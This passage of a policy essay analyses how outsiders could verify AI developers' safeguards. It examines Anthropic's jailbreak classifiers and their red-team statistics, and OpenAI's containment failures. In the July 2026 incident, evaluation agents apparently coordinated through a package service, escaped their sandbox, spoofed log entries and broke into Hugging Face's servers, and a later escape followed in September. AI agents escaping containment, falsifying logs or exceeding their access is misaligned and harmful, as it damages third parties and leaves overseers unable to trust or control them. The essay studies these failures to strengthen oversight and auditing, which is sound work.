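The filters must be "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers", Anthropic's first such system. The company promises to keep its protections equally strong or stronger and to report changes in its Risk Reports, such as the August *Risk Report* (2026). It adds that it can't make guarantees when attackers keep adapting.

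OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is vaguer. It commits the company to reducing risks to "acceptable levels" with "appropriate" measures. It mentions classifiers, automated detection and human review after release, and gives more detail on how OpenAI protects unreleased models. It counts a risk as severe if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, but it sets no figure for how well any safeguard must work. It says only that OpenAI "may" seek the views of outside experts on whether its safeguards are sufficient, so a reader cannot tell when the company has to.

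The table adds three other developers as Stelling and colleagues described their policies in 2025.

| Developer | Safeguard | Published standard | Measurable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Filters against chemical and biological misuse | At least as robust as its first version | Only by comparison with the old system |
| OpenAI | Filters, detection and human review | Risk at "acceptable levels" | No |
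| OpenAI | Encryption, access limits and isolation for unreleased models | "Appropriate" security | Partly, through outside security audits |
| Google DeepMind | Security against theft of models | Levels defined by the research organisation RAND | Partly |
| Meta | Measures against misuse | Risk reduced to "moderate" levels | No |
| G42 | Security against theft of models | Theft "highly unlikely" even for state-backed attackers | No |

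Standards for preventing theft are better than those for preventing misuse, probably because RAND had already published a scale that companies could use. The policies contain no comparable scale for filters. Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, compared five developers' policies with international risk-management standards and found that the policies often gave no reasons for their thresholds. They recommended that future AI standards require developers to justify their thresholds and report how they assess whether their safeguards work.

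Anthropic says it avoids detail because AI is changing too fast for it to specify in advance which tests and protections will be needed. This argument is fair for safeguards nobody has built yet, but less convincing for the company's filters, which it has been measuring for well over a year.

### Anthropic's classifiers

The filters are AI models. Anthropic writes rules, which it calls a constitution, about what counts as dangerous chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear content. It generates artificial examples from the rules and trains a classifier on them to recognise such content and stop the response. Sharma and colleagues' *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported on an early version. It led to 19 more refusals in 5,000 ordinary conversations, a rise of 0.38 percentage points, and added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model.

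In May 2025 Anthropic published its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report*, a redacted document arguing that its safeguards met the standard the company itself had written for models that might help with such weapons. This is close to the last step in the UK institute's process.

The latest detailed figures come from *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which describes a two-stage system. A small detector, called a probe, monitors the main model's internal activity as it writes. This adds almost no computation because the probe reuses what the main model has already computed. When the probe detects something suspicious, about 5.5% of the time, a separate classifier examines the whole exchange, and the system combines the two scores to decide whether to stop the response.

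The researchers ran the system alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 on real traffic for a month from 1 December 2025. They also paid people to attack it by looking for a method that would extract detailed answers to eight dangerous questions, and recorded a high-risk finding when a method worked on more than five. An answer counted if it met at least half as many scoring criteria as the answer from a model with no safeguards. The paper compares this system with three earlier designs.

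| System | High-risk findings | Attack attempts | Findings per 1,000 attempts | Real queries refused | Computing cost (older system = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

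The clearest improvement is in cost. If the older pair cost about as much as the version that Sharma and colleagues described, the new system adds less than 1% to the computing bill, so a developer could hardly call it too expensive.

The refusal rate is good too, but the paper's main comparison makes it look better than it should. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, which came from a different system and a sample of conversations. In their table, the older pair refuses 0.073%, and both intermediate designs refuse less than the new one. The 0.05% also includes refusals of dangerous requests, so the share of harmless queries refused must be somewhat lower. However, an average over all traffic can hide higher refusal rates for some users. The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, so a biologist might see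 many more refusals than one in 2,000.

Robustness is the hardest figure to interpret. One high-risk finding in 198,000 attempts does not mean that the filter misses one dangerous request in 198,000, because a method that extracted answers to four of the eight questions would not count as a high-risk finding. The best probe working alone let through around 1.4% of about 7,000 recorded attack exchanges. Both numbers describe robustness, but they differ by a factor of more than 2,000 because they count different things. A standard for robustness would have to specify which measure it uses.

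The paper also shows that the results depend heavily on who is attacking. None of the paid participants found a method that got the two-classifier system to answer all eight questions. Experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools. All the paper's authors work at Anthropic. They thank the UK institute and other outside bodies for attacking versions of the system, but the figures in the table are the company's own.

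### A performance standard for a misuse classifier

The offshore headings can turn these measurements into something a verifier could check. Every number in the following standard is invented for illustration.

| Heading | Illustrative standard | Developer's assurance | Verifier's check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Stops a response before it gives serious help with a biological weapon, as defined by a fixed scoring guide; refuses no more than 0.1% of all queries and 1% of legitimate biology queries | Scores a weekly sample of answers and refusals | Has biologists rescore some of the sample without seeing the developer's scores |
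| Availability | Screens at least 99.99% of exchanges from non-exempt users, on every product that gives access to the model | Log of outages and unscreened traffic | Compares the log with total traffic and sends test queries through each product |
| Reliability | Misses no more than 0.3% of attack prompts, at 95% confidence | Monthly test on at least 1,000 new prompts | Runs a separate set that the developer has not seen |
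| Survivability | Meets the standard again within 72 hours of the discovery of a general bypass; otherwise the developer restricts access | Repair records and practice drills | Repeats the attack, and variations on it, after the repair |
| Interaction | Works with each new version of the main model; if the classifier fails, the response stops | Test of the whole chain from prompt to blocked answer after every change | Witnesses a test with the classifier switched off |

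The functionality line needs a fixed scoring guide because Anthropic's researchers define a harmful answer by comparing it with what the unguarded model would have produced. As models improve, half of an unguarded answer becomes more useful to an attacker, so an answer that counts as harmful today might not count next year. Valves don't have this problem because gas is measured in cubic metres, a fixed unit.

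That line also limits both missed attacks and false refusals. Without a limit on false refusals, the developer could meet the limit on missed attacks by having the classifier refuse most questions about biology, including those from legitimate researchers.

Interactions between components matter here because the probe reads the internal activity of one particular model. Replacing that model could make the probe's readings meaningless even if the probe itself is unchanged. Anthropic also lets some trusted customers bypass the classifier, and anyone who takes over one of their accounts can bypass it too. The access controls therefore belong on the list of critical safeguards, with their own standard.

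Survivability is harder to apply to AI safeguards. For a classifier, the nearest equivalent to surviving a fire is performance after someone has found a way to bypass it. A fire damages one installation, but everyone can use a published bypass at once. The time allowed for repair therefore matters more than it would for a valve, and a developer might need to restrict access during the repair.

### What a clean test can support

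The reliability line allows a miss rate of 0.3% because that is what 1,000 clean tests can support. Suppose the classifier misses a proportion *p* of attack prompts, and the tester draws *n* prompts independently. The chance that it catches all of them is:

$$P(\text{no misses}) = (1-p)^n$$

If *p* is large, a clean result is unlikely. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

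$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With 1,000 clean trials, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3/1,000, or 0.3%. Supporting a limit of 1% takes about 300 clean trials, and supporting 0.1% takes about 3,000. The true rate may be much lower than the limit, but the test can't show that. Even at a true rate of 0.3%, about one prompt in 333 would get through, so the safeguard may not stop someone who can try hundreds.

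Even one miss raises the limit. If the classifier misses two prompts out of 1,000, the limit rises to about 6.3/*n*, or 0.63%, and the classifier fails the illustrative standard even though its measured miss rate is 0.2%. The developer would need about 2,100 prompts with only two misses to bring the limit back to 0.3%.

The formula depends on two conditions that are hard to meet in AI testing. One is that the test prompts must resemble the ones the claim covers, which is difficult because attackers will look for whatever the testers left out. A thousand trials without a failure on English prompts support a claim about similar English prompts, but they provide little evidence about other languages or attack methods nobody has invented yet.

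The trials must also be independent. Red-teamers made their 198,000 attempts on Anthropic's latest system in an estimated 1,736 hours, or about 114 an hour. At that pace, many must have been small variations on one idea. If a hundred variations fail for the same reason, they provide little more evidence than a single failure, but the formula would count them as a hundred separate successes for the classifier.

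Even if we count every attempt as independent, the evidence that the latest system is more robust than the older pair is weaker than it looks in the table. At the older rate of 0.0187 findings per thousand attempts, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 findings on average, and would produce one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The new system may well be more robust, but one finding against thirteen is not enough to establish that.

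Verifying a miss rate also does not establish the level of risk. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches an objective under which a system must have less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. No feasible number of test prompts could establish that directly. The developer would have to argue from the miss rate to the risk, using assumptions about how many people will try to misuse the system, how many have the skill and materials to use an answer, and what other safeguards they would meet. That argument needs a tested miss rate, which a verifier can check separately from the assumptions.

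### Whether a number invites gaming

Some would object that a numerical standard encourages developers to optimise for the test. If a classifier missed two prompts out of 1,000, the developer could train it on those two and run the same set again. The classifier would then pass, although it might still miss unfamiliar prompts. Offshore crews did something similar when they worked a sticking valve back and forth until it closed within the time limit.

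This can happen without any bad intent. Cunningham and colleagues took care to test their probes on attacks from red-teamers whose work had not been used to train the classifiers. But when they compared ways of combining two classifiers, they chose the weighting that let through the fewest attacks on the test set itself. This makes the result look better than it would on new attacks, though probably only slightly, since equal weights did almost as well. A company whose release date depended on the result would be more tempted to make choices like this.

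A numerical standard might also draw effort away from dangers that nobody has measured, and developers can improve their safeguards without one. According to Anthropic, having to meet its own deployment standard led it to develop increasingly accurate classifiers. That standard had no numerical threshold and required only that attackers with realistic resources be "highly unlikely" to get consistent, seriously dangerous help from the model.

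A verifier needs a numerical standard even if the developer's engineers do not. With a standard like "acceptable levels", an outsider can confirm that a classifier exists and that somebody has tested it, but no result could show that it falls short. An offshore verifier has the same problem with a deluge system that must provide "adequate coverage". Anthropic's comparison with its first classifiers is better because a result could in principle contradict it. To use it, a verifier would need to know exactly which version was the first, have a working copy, and have the same attackers test both systems. Even Anthropic's researchers changed the questions and the payments partway through their series of tests.

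The danger of gaming is a good reason not to let the developer control the test. If the verifier uses new, undisclosed prompts each time, the developer can only do well by building a classifier that copes with unfamiliar attacks. Testing this way is expensive, because the verifier needs biologists to write the prompts and, since a good set is itself dangerous, secure facilities to store them. Each set may also be usable only once, since the developer can read any prompt sent to its servers.

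Another approach is to measure performance against people instead of a fixed set of prompts. In February 2026 Anthropic set itself the goal of finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological classifiers at least as well as the hundreds of participants in its bug-bounty programme combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met the goal on 6 October 2026 after comparing an automated attack system with the bounties it had run on its biological-weapons classifiers between April and September. A goal like this is harder to game because the participants keep thinking of new attacks. But it measures how well Anthropic finds faults, and a company could do that very well and still have a weak classifier. Anthropic also planned to assess the result in a report of its own.

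On balance, the number seems worth having, provided that open-ended red-teaming continues with no pass mark. The experts who broke the two-classifier system found a weakness that a large paid programme had missed, and a fixed test might have missed it too. A verifier could treat such a discovery as grounds for revising the standard, even if the classifier still passed.

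## The July 2026 Hugging Face attack and the checks on containment

Anthropic built its filters to stop people from misusing a model. A developer also has to contain the model during testing, which OpenAI failed to do in July 2026. Its agents, copies of a model that carry out tasks with software tools, escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI later published a timeline of the events, so we can look for points where an independent verifier might have caught the problem.

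### From the first message to the attack

In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent must exploit a known flaw in a piece of software. The agent proves success by retrieving a "flag", a hidden string of data. OpenAI ran each agent in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no direct internet access. The sandboxes could reach a shared internal service that supplied software packages and had limited internet access. OpenAI also switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests to measure the models' full abilities.

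OpenAI's technical report of 26 August traces the trouble to training runs two months before the attack. On 12 May an agent that lacked a file left a note on the package service asking other agents for it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the service became a message board for agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart. By 26 May agents had used the service to reach the internet. An internal team noticed message-board activity and some of the forbidden internet access around that time.

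On 26 June agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator control of the package service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and responders worked out that an evaluation was using the service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. The activity continued until it crashed the service late on 4 July.

Responders found the administrator-level break-in only then. They took the service down, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the route they knew about, and had a rebuilt version online early on 6 July. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. Agents were on the internet again just after midnight on 8 July.

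On 10 July an agent found login credentials for Hugging Face that were already exposed on the internet. Over the next three days agents ran code on 41 of the company's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, it had reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its own data. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to the agents, and the company announced on 21 July that its models were responsible.

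Eleven days passed between the July escape and the alert that exposed it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI largely accepts this. The technical report says some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter account published the same day, says they "should have".

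### Where the investigations differ

OpenAI let three outsiders study the agents' behaviour at its offices for six days. Two came from METR, which tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports about 1,200 agents on the main message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. Roughly 95% of those ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers also use.

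The two investigations emphasize different motives. OpenAI's technical report describes agents trying to cheat by finding solutions online. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out how to generate the flags within hours, and were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. In their written reasoning, the agents assumed that the scorer would reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI's shorter account describes the same assumption and adds that the scorer never checked how a flag was obtained, so the attack gained the agents nothing. The difference matters for prevention because hiding the answers better would not by itself remove the agents' reason to attack.

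Both investigations trace much of the behaviour to impossible tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among these. The test's creators estimate that about 30–40% of all the tasks can't be solved in the intended way.

The accounts conflict more sharply over the records. OpenAI writes that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or roughly 7%. In one, the recorded command should have printed "REAL", but the transcript shows "SPOOFTEST". All the cases they found were small, obvious experiments. The two statements may concern different logs, but Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and neither side reconciles them. Offshore verifiers rely on records of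 tests they did not witness, but the equipment being tested cannot alter those records. Anyone verifying the containment of AI agents would need logs that the agents cannot alter.

The outside investigation also had limits. OpenAI set the dates it covered and could remove confidential information, although Wijk and colleagues say the text notes any removal that was important to their conclusions. They could not run the research model that led the attack. They had far too much material to read by hand, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. That model had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it misled them.

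Compared with offshore verification, the most serious limit on METR's work was its scope. The agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards, the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and the planned repairs. METR took no payment, but it was not free to ask the questions that a verifier would start with. Almost all the information about the containment comes from OpenAI, which brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to help validate its main findings. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has since called for outsiders to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, run the models involved and analyse their training data.

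### The offshore questions

An offshore verifier would first ask whether the company had put containment on its list of critical safeguards. OpenAI mentions no written list, but its account shows that the sandboxes were a deliberate safeguard, that the company had switched off other safeguards, and that the package service indirectly connected the sandboxes to the internet.

That service would qualify as critical under the offshore definition, because its failure could contribute substantially to a major accident. It would still have been easy to leave off a list of critical elements, because its job was to supply software. The decision of 27 June suggests that OpenAI did not treat the service as critical, though we can only infer this. Offshore, when a critical element fails, the duty holder must consider whether the remaining barriers justify continuing to operate. OpenAI does not explain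 why its staff let the run continue.

OpenAI describes network rules that varied by workload and balanced security against usefulness, but it gives no measurable requirement for how well the sandbox had to hold or how quickly staff had to detect an escape. It may have had an internal standard, but that standard probably did not include a demanding test before a restart, since the agents were back on the internet within about a day of the evaluations resuming. Responders had fixed the fault they found, like a crew that repairs one corroded valve without inspecting similar ones. A restart standard might have allowed evaluations to resume only after a team of strong models, under close supervision, had tried for a set number of hours to reach the internet and failed.

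OpenAI says only that it had "tested and validated this sandbox", not who did the testing or what they tried. Neither investigation mentions an outside tester, so the work was probably internal. An outsider might not have found the faults either, because the agents exploited previously unreported flaws in another company's software. A reviewer who compared the sandbox's settings with a checklist would probably have missed them.

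Later evidence strengthens the case for outside testing. Singh, in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, reported in October that METR and Redwood had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system, which OpenAI had by then spent about three months strengthening. This shows that outsiders could find faults that OpenAI's own staff had left in place, although it does not prove that the same people would have found the July flaws.

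Before the attack, OpenAI had a system for monitoring its models' chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. The system covered many training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but OpenAI says that it "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". The company estimates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That figure comes from OpenAI alone, and the company has revised the system since the attack, so the estimate is weaker evidence than a test on an unfamiliar incident would be.

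OpenAI had a good reason to switch off the filters, which would have stopped the models from showing what they could do. That reason doesn't apply to a monitor that watches an agent and alerts staff. A log of disabled safeguards, like the override log for a riser valve, would have recorded that the filters were off, the usual safety instructions were missing and the reasoning monitor was not connected. A verifier would not need to know much about hacking to ask what would reveal an escape. Verification would have been more likely to catch the missing monitor than any other gap in July, perhaps from the paperwork alone.

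An alert would have helped only if somebody had acted on it. On 27 June staff had an alert and a largely correct diagnosis, but eight days later, according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Offshore, the verification scheme must include a way for findings to reach suitably senior managers, and a failed valve test must be reported to the regulator.

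That reporting duty might have done more good than a verifier's visits. The agents first reached the internet through the package service only 46 days before the attack on Hugging Face, so a verifier who came as rarely as those who witness offshore deluge tests could have missed the whole episode. If OpenAI had been required to report the forbidden access in May, someone outside the company could have asked why training was continuing.

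### When the test itself is at fault

Other developers had similar accidents, some of which were the fault of whoever set up the test. In August 2026 Meta disclosed that a model it was developing had reached the internet and hacked another organisation's system. An independent company testing the model had misconfigured the test, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a press article that US Rep. Lieu's office reposted. Anthropic has also disclosed that its models accessed real organisations during evaluations, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026).

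Government testers can make mistakes like this too. Britain's AI Security Institute ran a test in which GPT-5.6 Sol had to find a way into a simulated network. The agents had open internet access but no explicit instructions on what they could and could not do with it. The model took two unsanctioned actions, including reusing a credential that another company's agent had left in public. OpenAI reports that the institute identified the missing instructions as a possible contributing cause.

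Bringing in an evaluator therefore adds equipment that somebody has to check. Offshore testing carries some of this risk too, but witnessing a valve test seldom endangers another company, whereas an AI evaluator may build the whole environment in which a dangerous model runs. If developers followed the offshore rule against checking one's own work, the evaluator could still report on the model's abilities, but someone else would have to verify the sandbox.

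### OpenAI's rules of August 2026

On 18 August OpenAI announced that, for two weeks, it had paused some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. It kept its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also describes new rules for containment and monitoring. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that these rules were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". OpenAI was also preparing for Astra, a new model with possibly critical hacking abilities.

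Several of the rules fit the headings of an offshore performance standard, though a verifier would need more detail before checking them.

| Heading | OpenAI's rule | What a verifier would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Untrusted code runs in more strongly isolated sandboxes, with tighter limits on internet access | A pass mark for attempts to escape |
| Availability | Monitors cover all training by reinforcement learning and all evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | A log of any run without a working monitor |
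| Reliability | Monitors check a model's internal activity as it produces each token, or fragment of text, and pass concerns to automated investigators | The share of real violations that the monitors miss |
| Survivability | One compromised workload or service must not be enough to give unauthorised internet access | Tests in which someone deliberately compromises each part |
| Interaction | Staff should pause the activity if they cannot rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes | Timed drills, including some when nobody answers |

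The 30-minute rule is the most useful of these because it sets a specific limit that OpenAI can fail to meet. When the monitoring system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the most serious kind of alert, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI must pause the run. A separate target allows up to 30 minutes between detecting a concern and sending the alert, so OpenAI could meet both targets and still take an hour to pause a run.

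An hour would be much faster than the response in July. The alert that exposed the agents came at 12:03 on 19 July, and at 16:48 an agent could still create a new administrator account. Under the rule, staff would have had to pause the activity by 12:33 or show that the alert was false.

OpenAI says teams are "expected to pause" the process if staff can't clear the alert in time. Some reports made this rule sound stricter, including eWeek's, which said the company halts the process "immediately". A riser valve closes by itself when it loses its signal, whereas OpenAI's rule depends on a costly decision by people who may be tired and working in the middle of the night. OpenAI says it is building a way to end evaluations automatically if the staff it pages do not respond.

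A verifier could test the existing rule by staging a violation without warning the staff and timing the response. The time limit does not cover violations the monitor misses, because the clock starts only when the monitor raises a concern, so the verifier would need to measure the miss rate separately. By the arithmetic used earlier for misuse filters, 300 independent staged violations without a miss would support a claim that the monitor misses no more than 1% of violations like them.

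OpenAI estimates that monitoring on this scale adds about 20% to the computing needed for the activity it covers, far more than Anthropic's latest filter adds. A company under pressure to save money would have a reason to exempt some runs, and an unmonitored run was part of the problem in July. A verifier should therefore check the coverage log at least as carefully as the monitor's accuracy.

### Safety cases before training

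In September OpenAI also proposed making a safety case for training new models. In the AI news commentary *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi doubted that the proposal would be enough but thought it would be "miles ahead" of current practice if OpenAI implemented it fully. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company had introduced safety cases by November. A model must now pass a safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and another before release to customers.

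Starting this early makes sense because the research model that led the attack was not meant for release, so a review tied to release would not have covered it. Similarly, an offshore production installation needs a verification scheme before its design is complete.

OpenAI's process gives outsiders less power, however. OpenAI says its internal Safety Advisory Group "may" review its decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. The committee might be demanding, but the published process does not require anyone outside OpenAI to check that the sandbox matches its description, or to accept the case, as HSE must offshore.

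### The failure of 20 September

On 20 September, about a month after OpenAI announced its new rules, a research model exploited a misconfiguration and got onto the internet again, with limited access for a short time. Singh's report gives the date as 2 September, probably a misprint, since other accounts give the 20th. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted by thezvi, reported that an agent had used the misconfiguration to query a public chatbot.

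The second failure did much less harm than the one in July, but it may be more worrying as evidence about OpenAI's repairs. Discovering an unknown flaw in another company's software is hard, but a verifier can look for a misconfiguration by comparing the actual settings with the intended ones. OpenAI had promised that a single compromised workload or service would not be enough to give a model unauthorised internet access. It is unclear from the public accounts whether one wrong setting defeated every layer of protection or several layers failed together. A verifier would want to know which happened, because if several layers failed together, they were less independent than OpenAI thought.

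OpenAI responded better in September than in July. In early July it blocked one route and resumed its cyber evaluations within two days. In September it halted training and evaluation of its most capable models, and it resumed reinforcement learning only on 1 October, after barring frontier training from the live internet. This is a better repair because it removes a connection that staff would otherwise have to keep configuring correctly. OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models continually try to break out, which amounts to regular assurance testing.

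On 22 October, three weeks after training had resumed, METR and Redwood announced the new vulnerabilities they had found. Singh's short report does not say how serious these were or whether OpenAI knew of them before the restart. A verifier would ask OpenAI to justify going ahead if it knew; otherwise, it resumed training without findings that the outside testing was meant to provide.

The September incident looks minor on its own, so grading each escape separately could hide the pattern, as it may have done with recurring deluge faults offshore. A verifier should treat the incident as a repeat failure of containment and look for a common cause. The verifier would also have more cases to compare, since OpenAI has now told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents.

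## The January 2026 proposal for auditing frontier AI companies

Six months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, 48 researchers published the most detailed plan so far for letting outsiders check what frontier developers say about safety. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes that auditors verify a developer's safety and security claims and judge its systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditors would have secure access to information the company does not publish.

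Miles Brundage, the lead author, used to head policy work at OpenAI. He launched AVERI, a non-profit institute that promotes such audits, in the same month as the proposal. Brundage says in *The Launch of AVERI* that the institute plans some pilot audits but does not aim to become the auditor. He expects accounting and testing firms or start-ups to take on the work, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). Several co-authors work for organisations that already evaluate models, including METR and Apollo Research, which would gain work and influence if companies adopted the plan.

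### What the audit covers

The plan sorts risks into four categories. Intentional misuse means people use a model for cyberattacks, weapons, fraud or other crimes. Unintended system behaviour means a model does something its developer and users did not want, from deleting critical files to escaping human control. Information security covers the theft or sabotage of models and data. The last category, emergent social phenomena, includes emotional dependence on AI and help with self-harm.

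Brundage and colleagues compared these categories with the 300 most recent entries in a public database of AI incidents. The incidents that fell outside the categories either did not involve frontier systems or did not cause very significant harm. This is a reasonable check, though it can't show whether the categories miss hazards that have not yet caused an incident.

The auditor would examine the whole company as well as its models because, according to the paper, an auditor can be right about the part it examined and wrong about the company. The paper calls this mistake an abstraction error. For example, an auditor might test the flagship product and never see a riskier research model, or the company might change a filter after the test. Safe components might also become dangerous in combination, or a company might defend its public service well and leave its stored models exposed.

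At least two of these errors could have happened at OpenAI. An audit of its products could have gone well without covering the unreleased research model behind most of the July attack, and a test of only the sandboxes could have missed the package service that connected them to the internet.

To avoid such errors, auditors would examine computing hardware and governance as well as the models and their safeguards. Hardware records might reveal a large undisclosed training run. Governance includes who can approve a release, how staff report incidents and whether the company habitually cuts corners.

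These audits require a lot of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send a model inputs and read its outputs. Grey-box access also shows some of the steps in between, such as the chain of thought. White-box access includes the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Auditors may also need training data, incident reports, board minutes, interviews with staff, and versions of the model without safeguards. To protect trade secrets, auditors could work on company premises or divide the sensitive material among themselves.

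Under the proposal, the auditor could widen its enquiry as problems emerged, and would have to report anything it could not examine. If the company refused access without good reason, the auditor should count that against the company. METR had much less freedom in July, when its agreement with OpenAI ruled out assessing how well the safeguards worked. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, leaves more to developers, who in its account of current practice may bring in outside assessors whenever, and in as much depth as, seems most useful.

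### Four levels of assurance

Audits differ in how much the auditor takes on trust, so the paper defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). It uses "assurance" to mean the confidence that an audit's conclusion deserves, whereas in offshore verification the word means the duty holder's own testing.

| Level | Duration | What the auditor takes on trust | Example of a conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Most of what the company says about itself | Three weeks of testing produced no evidence that this system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks |
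| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | That the sampled areas are typical and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | The auditor reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure for this model |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | The company carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size |
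| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | That well-studied cryptography is sound and nobody has invented a completely new way to cheat | The company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to evade them |

An AAL-1 audit covers a single system. It can find dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests, or obvious gaps between a company's policies and its documents, but it reveals little about the rest of the company. The paper counts METR's review of an Anthropic risk report among the first audits at this level.

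At AAL-2 the auditor relies mainly on evidence it gathers itself. It repeats a sample of the company's tests, interviews staff about what they do in practice, and checks that the model it tested is the one customers use. These steps should expose carelessness and selective reporting, but a company that set out to hide something could probably still do so.

An AAL-3 auditor may examine any system or decision, and it reviews major training runs and releases as they happen. AAL-4 is designed for a company or country determined to cheat. The paper borrows this level from arms control and suggests it might one day support an agreement between the United States and China.

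The paper estimates, with "very high uncertainty", that AAL-1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 $1 million or more, and the top levels several million dollars a year. It recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

Naming a level would make vague promises easier to judge. In September 2026 six technology companies signed a White House document pledging to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). A company could claim to have kept that promise after a three-week test of one model.

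Each higher level combines more time, more access and a wider scope, but in July these did not increase together. METR and Redwood had only six days, less than a typical AAL-1 audit, and a much narrower question, but they could study far more internal material than AAL-1 requires. An audit report would therefore have to state its scope as well as its level, as the paper also recommends.

### One claim at each level

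Suppose a developer claims that its monitor covers all internal agents. At AAL-1, the auditor might read a description of the monitor, interview the person responsible for it and get a signed statement that coverage is complete. The auditor might also have an agent on the audited system attempt a few forbidden actions to see whether alerts appear. The auditor could then report that the monitor worked on that system during the test, and that the company says it runs everywhere else. Before the July attack, OpenAI's reasoning monitor covered most internal use of coding agents, so a test on a covered agent might have found no problem.

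At AAL-2, the auditor would need a list of agent runs that doesn't come from the monitor, since the monitor's own log will omit any run it did not cover. Records of how the company allocated its computing power could supply one. The auditor would draw a random sample of runs from those records and look for each in the monitor's log. By the same arithmetic as for misuse filters, 300 runs without a gap would support a claim that no more than 1% are unmonitored. The company claimed to cover all of them, however. If one run in 1,000 is unmonitored, the chance that a sample of 300 includes none of those runs is:

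$$0.999^{300} \approx 0.74$$

The auditor would therefore miss the gap about three times in four. It would do better to sample mainly the runs where a gap is most likely or most dangerous, such as hacking tests with the filters switched off. That sample would no longer give a rate for the whole company, but in July it would probably have revealed that the monitor did not run on the evaluations involved.

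An AAL-3 auditor would try to account for all of a company's computing power. Suppose the company's data centres supply 10 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and the auditor can match 9.9 million to monitored runs or other known work. The remaining 100,000 would keep about 140 chips busy all month. That might be too few chips to train a frontier model, but they could run many agents. Such accounting is therefore better for ruling out secret training runs than for confirming that a monitor covers every agent.

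At AAL-4, the auditor would assume that someone may have falsified the records. The chips would have to produce evidence of what they had run, and any alteration of the logs would have to be detectable. Several independent teams would inspect the data centres without notice, while another team tried to run an unmonitored agent undetected.

Even complete coverage would not establish that the monitor works, so the auditor would still have to test its miss rate at any level.

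### Why the top levels are not ready

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged AAL-3 at least very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. They thought the methods for AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and those for AAL-4 in late 2027 if significant investment began soon.

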